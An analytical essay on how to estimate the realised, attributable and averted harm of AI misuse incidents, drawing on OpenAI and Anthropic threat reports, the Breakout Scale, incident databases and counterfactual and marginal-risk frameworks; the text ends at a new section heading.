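# Estimating the Counterfactual Harm of AI Misuse Incidents

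## What misuse reports say and what they leave out

An AI misuse incident occurs when people use an AI model to deceive, steal from, attack or otherwise harm others, or to prepare to do so. These people include scam gangs, lone hackers and state propaganda offices. AI developers look for such cases among their customers, ban the accounts they find and describe some of the cases in public threat reports. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published these reports since early 2024, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, since at least March 2025.

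Misuse reports contain a lot of detail about who did what with a chatbot, but they seldom include estimates of how much harm followed, how much of it would have happened anyway, or how much the ban prevented. The last two estimates are counterfactual, which means they depend on what would have happened if one specified thing had been different, such as the misusers having no AI model or nobody banning them. A developer deciding whether to release a stronger model needs these estimates because the same list of banned accounts could reflect a growing danger or a long run of failed attempts.

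Three reports give a fair picture of how AI companies report misuse: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The Anthropic report covers seven areas of harm, from hacking and fraud to biology and conventional weapons.

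### How a developer finds and stops an operation

Misuse investigations start with a signal. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists automated detection tools, the staff who enforce the company's rules, outside partners and public information as the usual sources. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers, programs that screen requests for dangerous content, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Competitors also provide leads. Meta pointed OpenAI to a Russian account that wrote articles about African politics, and OpenAI pointed Anthropic to a producer of fake grassroots tweets in Kenya.

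Investigators then read an account's activity as a whole, because misuse may not be visible in a single exchange. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes following patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges with the model. In a case Anthropic investigated, a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps used Claude to write the messages of supposed singles. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the money-making was visible in any single exchange. To work out who is behind the accounts, investigators rely on clues such as language and working hours, and sometimes on the offenders' carelessness. For example, OpenAI found users in Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

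The developer finally bans the accounts, adjusts its detection tools and, where it sees fit, shares its findings with other companies and governments. Developers call this a disruption, a term that describes the company's actions but not what happened to the operation. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system runs on local machines with local models, so Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's access to Claude but left the surveillance in place. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days.

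A developer sees parts of an operation that few others see, such as the planning, discarded drafts and staff appraisals. It usually can't see what happens from the point where harm could begin. Anthropic writes that its visibility into an influence operation, which tries to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it, "ends once it's live". Investigators then have to search the open internet for text that matches what the model wrote. OpenAI searched for seven tweets that a user with links to the Russian network Rybar had generated from one prompt, and found six of them on X. Investigators can't search private email this way. When users who were probably in China had ChatGPT draft suspicious job offers to American officials, OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had sent them.

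Hacking is a partial exception, because the model itself may run the commands inside a victim's network, and the developer can then see the data leave. That is probably why Anthropic gives counts of stolen records for the hacking cases it reports but no counts of persuaded voters for the influence cases.

### What a case study contains

OpenAI describes each of its February cases under four headings: actor, behaviour, completions (what the model produced) and impact. One case is a romance scam that OpenAI named "Date Bait". The scammers, very likely based in Cambodia, used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and a direct software connection to OpenAI's models to target Indonesian men. They ran social media advertisements aimed at interests such as golf and yachts. The advertisements led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to the messaging app Telegram. There,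 the gang's workers used ChatGPT to help persuade the men to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "tasks", ending with a final demand that the gang called the "kill". ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and produced daily reports with an estimated "kill" value for each target.

Under "impact", OpenAI writes that the gang's own messages suggest it was targeting hundreds of people at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but that it could not verify either claim. OpenAI doesn't give a total or say how long this went on, so readers can't calculate a total from the daily figure. It also doesn't estimate how much the gang would have taken without ChatGPT, although it notes that romance scams long predate AI and that the targeted advertisements seem to have been a key driver of engagement.

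Anthropic's cases are similar, and many end with a list of technical traces, such as web domains and account names, that other companies can use to recognise the same operation. These lists are a sign that developers write largely for other defenders, who need to know what an operation looks like and have less use for an estimate of the harm it caused.

The numbers in misuse reports mostly measure activity. An operation that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency filled about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most of what investigators found drew little visible response. The amount of content an operation produces doesn't reliably indicate even how many people see it. Six tweets that OpenAI matched to a single prompt ranged from 57 views to over 150,000, a gap that OpenAI attributed to how many followers each account had.

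### How many cases carry a figure for harm

The three reports contain about 52 case studies, depending on how one divides the larger ones. Only two give any figure for how much money victims lost. One is "Date Bait", and the other describes a gang that posed as law firms recovering money for scam victims and may have taken thousands of dollars from individual victims. Both figures are based on the scammers' own messages.

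| Report | Case studies | Cases with a figure for victims' losses in money | What the cases count instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 7 | 2, both unverified | Views, followers, posts, fake accounts |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | 2 | 0 | Spread of posts, which was minimal |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | About 43 | 0 | Stolen records, organisations attacked, articles, fake accounts, messages |

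The only sums of money in Anthropic's report are ones that offenders asked for or claimed to have received. One hacker asked for between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for stolen data. Another claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from companies after breaking into them.

A looser test that accepts the amount of stolen data as a rough measure of harm gives a higher count. Anthropic's cyber section gives such a figure for five of its six hacking groups, including more than 300,000 national identity records taken from a North African government agency. The harm from a stolen record still depends on what the thief does with it. The dating-app case, the only one on fraud, lists more than 4,700 invented personas and at least 25,000 people who talked to them within two weeks, but not how much those people paid.

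Influence operations are usually rated on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far their content spreads. Eight of Anthropic's nine influence cases have a rating, as do most of OpenAI's. None of the cases in the three reports includes a measure of whether people who saw the content changed their minds. Some harm is not quantified at all, such as when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement described dissidents who posted less, or gave up entirely, under a campaign of harassment. OpenAI could not confirm all of this, but wrote that such claims "should not be taken lightly".

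No case in any of the three reports has a figure for what would have happened without AI. Anthropic's report comes closest, since its cyber section "attempts to measure uplift" in speed, scale and depth. Uplift is the increase in what an actor can do, or in how often they succeed, that comes from using AI. But Anthropic makes the comparison in words and not numbers when it writes that campaigns by small groups or single people "would have required many skilled operators" a year earlier. Its definition of uplift also combines a boost in capability with an increase in harm, though one can occur without the other. The French agency's thousands of articles, for example, were a large gain in output but had very few apparent readers.

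The missing comparison is a bigger problem because AI often did only part of the work. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a campaign that used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting a supposed think tank. The articles on the think tank's website came from elsewhere, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI sampled were copies of other people's work. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports on a front organisation in Latin America that published a good deal of original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Only part of any effect these operations had can be due to the model.

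Readers also can't work out a base rate from these cases, meaning how often something happens in a defined population, such as the share of all influence operations that reach a real audience. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel. In one passage, it does start from something like a defined population. It searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

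### Realised, attributable and averted harm

A little notation keeps the different questions about harm apart. Let Y(a,d) be the harm that a particular group of offenders does over a fixed period. The value of a is 1 if they have the AI model and 0 if they do not. The value of d is 1 if the developer disrupts them and 0 if it does not. Then:

- *Realised harm* is Y(1,1), the harm that the offenders did in fact cause, with the model and despite the ban.
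- *Attributable harm* is Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), realised harm minus the harm the same people would have done without the model. Here d is 0 in the second term because a developer cannot ban people who never used its service.
- *Averted harm* is Y(1,0) − Y(1,1), the harm they would have done had nobody disrupted them, minus the harm they did.

Suppose a gang steals $20,000 a month when its members write every message themselves and $80,000 a month when they use a chatbot. The developer bans the gang after three months, and its members write their own messages for the rest of the year. Over the year they steal three times $80,000 plus nine times $20,000, so the realised harm is $420,000. Without the chatbot they would have stolen $240,000, so the attributable harm is $180,000. With the chatbot all year they would have stolen $960,000, so the ban averted $540,000.

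Attributable and averted harm add up to Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), here $720,000, which is the extra harm the chatbot would have made possible if the developer had never intervened. How that sum divides between the two depends on the date of the ban. A low figure for attributable harm may therefore mean that the model was of little use to the offenders, or that the developer caught them early. If the gang had disbanded on the day of the ban, it would have stolen $240,000, the same amount it would have stolen by hand over the full year. Attributable harm would then be zero, even though the chatbot had quadrupled the gang's takings until then.

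The results also depend on the baseline, the alternative used for comparison. If the gang could have used a rival's equally good chatbot from the start, and could switch to it on the day of the ban, the harm attributable to this developer's model and the harm averted by the ban are both zero, even though the victims lost $960,000.

Only realised harm can be observed, because only one of these histories takes place, and observing it requires bank records or victims' complaints, which a developer rarely has. The other two quantities always require an estimate of something that did not happen. A refusal occasionally provides some evidence for that estimate. In October 2025 the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later the user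 asked it to polish a status report, from which OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. This is evidence of what happens without ChatGPT's help in planning, but not of what happens without AI, since the same user described teams that worked with Chinese models.

### Three views of what makes an incident matter

People who disagree about how serious an incident was are often measuring different things. Some judge it by the harm it did, whatever made that harm possible. Others judge it by what AI added, so for them a ruinous fraud is poor evidence about AI if the gang could have run it just as well by telephone. Others think an incident matters as a warning of something worse, even if it hurt nobody. OpenAI took this last view in June about accounts, probably run from China, that had posted about data centres and electricity prices to almost no audience. It said their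 significance lay in "what they reveal about the intentions" of the people behind them.

These views differ on several questions, most of them at least partly factual. What would the offenders have done without the model, and how easily could they have found another? How many incidents go undetected, and do the published ones resemble them? Does a failed operation make a damaging one more likely later, or does it suggest that the method does not work? Should a developer weigh all the harm that people could do with its model, or only the harm they could not have done with the tools they already have?

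## The view that an incident matters by the harm it did

The argument for judging an incident by its harm is that harm is the reason people object to misuse. Fraud is wrong because people lose their savings, and hacking is wrong because it exposes people's records and shuts down services they rely on. On this view, an incident that harmed nobody should rank among the least important, however ingenious the offenders or advanced their model.

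Harm is also the part of an incident that outsiders can check. A bank can confirm a loss and a researcher can find out whether real people shared a post, but attributable and averted harm can only be estimated. In October 2024 OpenAI put "Stop News", an operation apparently run by a Russian marketing company, in the third of six impact categories, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add content without the sites' administrators knowing. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered the rating by one category.

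Supporters of this view also worry about making offenders look more effective than they were. Many offenders report to a boss or sell to a client, so they have reasons to exaggerate. Russian operatives whom OpenAI banned in October 2026 took credit in their internal reports for events they had not caused, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A Turkish company that sold an election-manipulation platform for use in Malaysia advertised it as "military-grade", and its dashboards counted views that its own fake accounts had generated. An analyst who treats output or ambition as impact repeats these exaggerations. If voters then believe that foreign trolls can swing their elections, even a failed operation has achieved part of its aim.

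### How the Breakout Scale works

Influence operations are a hard case for this view, because any harm they do happens largely in people's minds. Investigators therefore fall back on the Breakout Scale, which the propaganda researcher Ben Nimmo published in 2020 through the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. According to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020), analysts can use it to measure impact "without having to measure changes in behavior". A breakout occurs when content passes from the accounts and groups where the operators planted it into a community that takes it up. The six categories are:

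- *Category One*: the content stays on one platform and in one community.
- *Category Two*: the content appears on several platforms without breaking out on them, or it breaks out into other communities on a single platform.
- *Category Three*: the content breaks out on several platforms, but mainstream media do not carry it.
- *Category Four*: the content leaves social media, and mainstream outlets carry it.
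- *Category Five*: politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
- *Category Six*: the operation leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Operators can move from Category One to Category Two on their own by opening accounts on a second platform. Each further step up to Category Five requires other people to spread the content.

### Ratings of real operations

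OpenAI first reported on influence operations in May 2024, and none of the five it described scored above Two (Dark Reading, *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, 2024). By October 2026, ratings from OpenAI and Anthropic ranged from One to Five.

| Operation and developer | Rating | Evidence of spread | Main uses of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs", probably from China (OpenAI) | One | Posts on X with little or no engagement | Comments, cartoons, work reports |
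| About 70 fake news sites run from France (Anthropic) | Two | The network's own sites and X accounts | Writing and rewriting articles |
| Election platform for Malaysia (Anthropic) | Two | Several platforms, no sign of real communities | Voter targeting, running fake accounts, fake news |
| Fake-news pipeline in Bangladesh (Anthropic) | Three | Matching videos on channels across three platforms | Headlines, stories, prompts for images |
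| International Burke Institute, from Russia (OpenAI) | Low Three | Few views for most posts, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Promotional posts, logos |
| Radio operation in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Four | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram, local news outlets | Scripts, posts, staff contracts |
| "Dark Clark", from Russia into Latin America (OpenAI) | Five | News coverage and a politician's response | Internal reports, some forged documents |

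The "Tech and Tariffs" accounts criticised American technology policy, and a connected set of fake accounts claimed that a breach of ChatGPT had exposed their data. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reports no sign that any real account with a large following repeated the claim. OpenAI still wrote that the operation "should raise concerns", partly because Chinese networks had used similar tactics against Western rare-earth companies. Someone who judges by harm would reply that OpenAI was not harmed, and that its own report probably brought the false claim more readers than the fake accounts had. OpenAI put the operation in Category One. Tweets from an Iranian operation in the same category typically drew 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments.

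The radio operation at the other end of the table had a real audience from the start. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to write pro-Russian material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded in 2017. The operators also got airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian media training programme.

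"Dark Clark" is one of two cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026. It is the first Category Five operation that OpenAI has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operatives wrote that they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring professed Bandera supporters from entering the country. Other fakes from the operation, including supposedly leaked documents, circulated online. Antoniuk reports that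 a few of the claims spread far enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

In the other October case, operators from Iran invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. That figure is only an upper limit on the outlet's potential audience, but the articles still had far better prospects of reaching people than the operators' batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. OpenAI found that in both cases, stories placed in established outlets appeared to reach more people than fake accounts did.

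### What a rating leaves out

A high rating shows that content spread, but not that anyone believed it or acted on it. The Polish politician's proposal put "Dark Clark" in Category Five. OpenAI wrote that the fake "both fed on, and fed into" existing tensions between Ukrainians and Poles, but nobody knows how many minds it changed. Researchers can sometimes measure such changes, for example in persuasion experiments. Bateman, Hickok and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations*, concluded that these operations can measurably affect beliefs and behaviour, but that research had not yet answered policymakers' most pressing questions.

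The scale is also a poor guide to how many people saw an operation's content. The "Stop News" YouTube channel listed about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had re-shared them and kept the operation in Category Two. The Burke Institute campaign got a higher rating, although most of its posts had few views.

Anthropic's ratings for Bangladesh and Malaysia show that a higher category can mean little. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for livestreams to rural supporters of the Awami League, a party then out of power. In Malaysia, the Turkish company's platform combined about a thousand fake accounts with census data and millions of voter records covering all 222 constituencies, and produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition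 politician. Anthropic found no evidence that the Bangladeshi videos reached a wider audience or that the Malaysian operation broke out into real communities. It rated the Bangladeshi operation higher because videos matching that operation's output had appeared on several channels on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

Category Three is supposed to require breakout, so the Bangladeshi rating holds only if the channels belonged to people outside the operation who chose to run the videos. Anthropic does not establish who ran the channels. If the operator did, the pipeline belongs in Category Two with the Malaysian platform, and its higher rating reflects only extra accounts. The two ratings don't show that the Bangladeshi operation did more harm.

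Some operations don't need a large audience at all. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral and shows its limits with others. Anthropic's report has at least two examples of the latter:

- A user linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates ghost-wrote testimony on Sudan for the UN Human Rights Council, where a few diplomats matter more than a million viewers. Anthropic rated this Category Three on the strength of the accompanying social media campaign.
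- Operators linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had an AI agent impersonate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts. They also compiled profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest histories. The rating was Category Two, but the danger to those people doesn't depend on how many others saw the group's posts.

In a milder case, the Burke Institute's website listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had ever heard of the institute. Having one's name on a propaganda site is a modest harm that a measure of reach does not capture. The Jerusalem Post reports that the institute has rejected the allegations against it.

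Finally, a rating doesn't measure what AI contributed, and the two highest-rated operations in the table gained their audiences mostly through other means. Radio Lengo Songo had a transmitter and a Russian sponsor years before Claude existed. In "Dark Clark", OpenAI mostly saw the operators use ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, not campaign content. The Iranian operators relied on AI more heavily. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped them write text that legitimate outlets would publish, and that such an operation would have struggled more with this a few years ago. The rise from Category Two in 2024 to Category Five in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI is making propaganda more effective, and it is based on a handful of cases that one company found and chose to publish.

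### Severity ratings in general incident databases

Databases of AI incidents include fraud, discrimination and accidents, so a measure of spread can't be applied to every entry. The OECD runs a monitor that sorts news reports into incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have. For the Burke Institute campaign, OECD's *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026) explains its classification partly by noting that the operation used ChatGPT to generate content spreading false narratives, which would be equally true if nobody had read the content.

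The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is more detailed. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed a version from June 2026 with 1,498 incidents, 567 of them in the category for malicious actors. Each incident has severity ratings for ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm, and each kind has three ratings:

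- *Direct* severity covers harm that the record ties directly to the incident.
- *Indirect* severity covers secondary harm.
- *Inferred* severity covers harm that a rater deduces from the information about the incident.

Suppose a gang clones a woman's voice to rob her father. The stolen money would be direct financial harm, and the cost to relatives who then have to support him might be indirect. A rater might also infer privacy harm, even if no report mentions it, because the gang must have obtained recordings of her. Only the direct rating comes close to a harm that somebody could verify, so anyone using the data to rank incidents by harm should keep direct, indirect and inferred harm separate.

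The ratings are also ordinal. They rank incidents without fixing the distance between ranks, so nobody can say how many moderate incidents equal a severe one. Giudici and colleagues work around this by measuring how concentrated the ratings are, and find the strongest concentration in environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. But concentration describes how ratings are distributed rather than how much harm occurred, so this result doesn't identify the categories in which people suffered most.

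*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which curators of the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, often gave the same incident different severity ratings because they had incomplete information. There seems to be no published figure for how often raters agree on MIT's data. Disagreement matters less for ranking types of harm. Vei and colleagues' ranking stayed stable when they added noise to the ratings in another database, but a developer deciding how seriously to take a single incident can't count on errors averaging out in this way.

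### Harm that was only narrowly prevented

Critics object that counting only the harm done leaves out disasters that somebody stopped in time. A gang that lost its AI accounts the day before it was going to empty a pension fund would score the same as a gang that never had a workable plan.

This is a good objection to counting only realised harm. But averted harm is also harm to people, so a supporter of this view can include it as a separate estimate, with evidence that the harm was likely. The radio operation provides such evidence. Its operator asked Claude to name real individuals as militants to draw security action against them, and Claude refused. The operator had a station that broadcast daily and was preparing material for the president's spokesperson, so the danger to those individuals was real. The refusal may have averted serious harm, though perhaps not all of it, since the operator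 turned to anonymous sources instead.

The evidence is much thinner for the French network of fake news sites. Anthropic writes that it stopped the network "early, before it could build an authentic audience". But the network created most of its fake accounts in June and July 2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards. The network therefore had at least four months to find readers and mostly failed. A large estimate of averted harm would need a reason to think the network would have done better in the following months.

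The reply is weakest for catastrophes with little or no precedent, because there is no record of how often such attempts succeed. Estimates of the harm averted when Anthropic blocked the chikungunya request in May 2026 could range from none to an epidemic, which is too wide to be much help to a developer deciding what to do next.

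## The view that an incident matters by what AI added

People who judge an incident by what AI added agree that harm to victims is what counts, but they don't hold an AI developer responsible for harm that would have happened without its model. Suppose a large gang steals $10 million a year with the help of a chatbot and would have stolen $9.9 million by telephone. A small gang steals $1 million with the same chatbot and would have stolen only $100,000 without it. The large gang does ten times as much harm, but on this view the small gang is the more serious case for the developer, because the chatbot adds $900,000 to the small gang's thefts and only $100,000 to the large gang's.

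The view is appealing as an account of responsibility, because a developer controls who can use its model but has no control over telephones. It also affects where a developer should direct its effort. Safeguards take staff time and sometimes block legitimate requests from novelists, security researchers and virologists. If a filter blocks a scammer's request for a message and he then writes it himself, the filter has burdened the developer and its honest users without saving any victim money. A developer that ranked the gangs by the harm they did would start with the large one, and could save that gang's victims at most $100,000 a year by taking the chatbot away.

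But the argument doesn't cover everything a developer can do. Chat logs can show who belongs to a gang and whom it is targeting. If the developer gives that evidence to the police and they arrest the large gang, the arrests may prevent thefts of $10 million a year, even though AI was responsible for only 1% of them. What AI added is therefore a better guide to what a model should refuse than to which cases a developer should report to the police.

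### The counterfactual account of harm

Moral philosophers have a similar idea, the counterfactual comparative account of harm. On this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula. Let U₁ be how well off a person is after the action, and U₀ how well off she would have been after a default action that serves as the comparison. Then:

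harm = E[max{0, U₀ − U₁}]

E is the average over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. The formula includes only outcomes in which the person would have been better off under the default. A matching formula measures benefits, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's overall effect on her expected welfare.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive. But the mild treatment kills nobody, so its harm is zero, while the risky one kills 20% of the half who would have recovered untreated, or 10% of all patients.

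The same distinction matters for fraud. Suppose a gang that would have defrauded 80 pensioners by telephone uses a chatbot to defraud 100 young investors online instead, and that each victim loses $1,000 in either case. The net attributable harm is $20,000. The formula gives $100,000 of harm to the investors and $80,000 of benefit to the pensioners. A developer that reported only the net figure would overlook the 100 people who lost money because of its model.

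The result depends heavily on the default. Richens and colleagues let the analyst choose it rather than assuming that it is always to do nothing. Someone who doesn't give a stranger a set of golf clubs has not harmed him, but a shop clerk who withholds clubs that a customer has paid for has harmed the customer. Both people end up without clubs, but only the clerk had a duty to hand them over. Likewise, an analyst could compare a model that lacks a standard fraud filter with no model at all, or with the same model plus the filter. The second comparison fits a complaint that the developer was careless, and will usually give a smaller figure.

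Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define a closely related quantity, the counterfactual harm gap. It is the expected value of max{0, Y₀ − Y₁}, where Y₀ is the outcome under a baseline decision, Y₁ is the outcome under the decision being considered, and each is 1 if things go well for the person and 0 if they don't. They calculate the expectation from an AI system's internal model of the world, because they want to know how much harm the system would expect from its decisions. Their definition isn't meant for judging developers, but it shows that the answer depends on whose model of the world is used to estimate the outcome that wasn't observed. A developer who thinks a gang would have switched to another chatbot and a critic who thinks it would have given up can apply the same formula to the same evidence and still disagree about the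 harm.

### The probability that AI was necessary

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a scam succeeded, analysts can use the probability of necessity, a measure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred.

Suppose scammers succeed in 12 of every 100 attempts with AI and in 4 of every 100 without it. At most 4 of the 12 successes would have happened anyway, so at least 8 needed AI. All 12 needed it if the 4 attempts that would have succeeded without AI are among the 88 that failed with it. The probability of necessity therefore lies between 8/12, or 67%, and 100%.

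Even this range assumes that scammers with and without AI are otherwise alike. If AI users are more skilled, and would have succeeded in 10 of 100 attempts without AI, the lower limit falls from 67% to 2/12, or 17%. Getting a single figure of 67% also requires assuming that AI never turns a success into a failure, which could be wrong if, for example, a chatbot invents a detail that makes a victim suspicious. Richens and colleagues point out that data alone can't settle the matter, because nobody can observe the same case both with and without the cause.

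The calculation also assumes that AI does not change the number of attempts. If AI lets the same scammers make 1,000 attempts in the time they used to need for 100, they succeed 120 times instead of 4, and 116 of the 120 successes, or 97%, are due to AI. Comparing success rates alone would badly understate what AI added to a mass-messaging scam.

Developers rarely have either success rate. Uplift trials, in which researchers give AI to some participants at random, can make the groups with and without AI alike, but the participants aren't usually criminals. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has analysts first estimate each step of a scenario as if nobody had language models, using base rates, past cases and expert advice, and then estimate how much the models change each step. This at least forces them to write down a figure for the world without AI.

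### The marginal-risk framework

In AI policy, the idea took shape in a dispute over open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Developers can't withdraw such a model or see what people do with it. Critics warned that open models could help people to make weapons or run scams, and defenders replied that the same help was available elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the dispute should turn on marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what closed models or older tools such as web search already pose. They proposed six steps for assessing it, and worked through the example of people who use AI to turn photographs of someone into sexual images without consent:

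1. *Identify the threat*, including who the offenders are and what resources they have. These offenders are mostly individuals or online groups who target people they know or public figures.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 such images with older techniques.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates removals across platforms.
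4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* Users can adapt open models to depict a particular person, and people without editing skills can then use the adapted model.
5. *Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk.* Many image models run on a phone, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible, but a crackdown on specially adapted models is.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Even if future models have strong safeguards, offenders will go on using the ones they already have.

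Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of attackers succeeding with open models. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They stressed that the gaps left these studies insufficient to show an increase in risk but did not make them wrong.

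Most misuse case studies would fail the same test. OpenAI's account of "Date Bait", for example, covers the first step and part of the second but has no evidence for the fourth.

Marginal-risk judgements can also go out of date quickly. In 2026 Anthropic found Chinese-speaking hackers who had set Claude to search network equipment for flaws around the clock. One of their workflows produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Claude is a closed model, so the case doesn't refute the 2024 judgement about open models, but an analyst could hardly rely on that judgement today.

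Later authors have mostly accepted the comparison and argued about the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares marginal risk to a European transport rule that a new system must pose no more risk than the best existing ones. AI developers have no such shared baseline. Some compare their models with human performance and others with rivals' models, a baseline that changes as rivals release new ones. If every new model adds 5% to the risk that existing models pose, no single release looks alarming, but the total risk doubles after 15 releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope. It suggests comparing a new model with standard tools such as web search, and recommends against comparing it with every available model because some are widespread and poorly safeguarded.

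*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still finds the approach useful for open models, but reports that most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with existing tools and models. It also argues that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm will follow, because users may later remove a model's protections through further training. It therefore recommends deciding in advance which conditions would trigger a new comparison.

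### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic is more descriptive and looks at uplift in cyberattacks in terms of speed, scale and depth. It doesn't define the terms separately, but judging by its cases, speed is how fast attackers move from one step to the next, scale is how many targets they can handle, and depth is how far they get into a victim's systems. One group, for example, went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

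All three kinds of uplift appear in the case of a French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties, news outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacker used Claude to write and debug a new attack on WordPress, a program for running websites, in a single session. The hacker got into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list, and tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. The stolen data included about 140,000 records with information on people's political opinions. The hacker combined stolen material with older leaks in a search engine on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

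Turning this into an amount of harm requires more numbers. The harm from a hacking campaign is roughly n × p × L, where n is the number of targets, p is the share that the attackers break into and L is the average harm per break-in. With a subscript 1 for the campaign that took place and 0 for the campaign the same hacker would have run without AI:

attributable harm = n₁p₁L₁ − n₀p₀L₀

Anthropic's description gives n₁ (42) and a minimum for p₁ (one third). The other four numbers are missing. AI accounts for about 4 break-ins if the hacker could have broken into 10 of the organisations with ordinary tools, and for all 14 if the hacker could have broken into none. Anthropic's view that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier supports the higher figure but doesn't establish it. Removing only Claude might have changed less than removing all AI, because the hacker's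 system also used findings from other models and a publicly available attack framework.

The harm per break-in is even harder to estimate, and knowing that AI made the hacker faster doesn't help. Some people listed in the search engine may have lost their jobs or received threats, and others may never learn that they are in it. Many of its tens of millions of rows came from earlier leaks, so a determined harasser might have found some of the same people without it.

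Anthropic cautions that an attack's autonomy is separate from its harm, and notes that a human directed every step in several of its most serious cases. It argues that AI lowers the cost of attacks but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, so attackers go after targets that weren't worth the trouble before. If that is right, counting the victims nobody would have bothered to attack before would give a better estimate of the harm attributable to AI than any measure of hours saved.

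### When several models would have done

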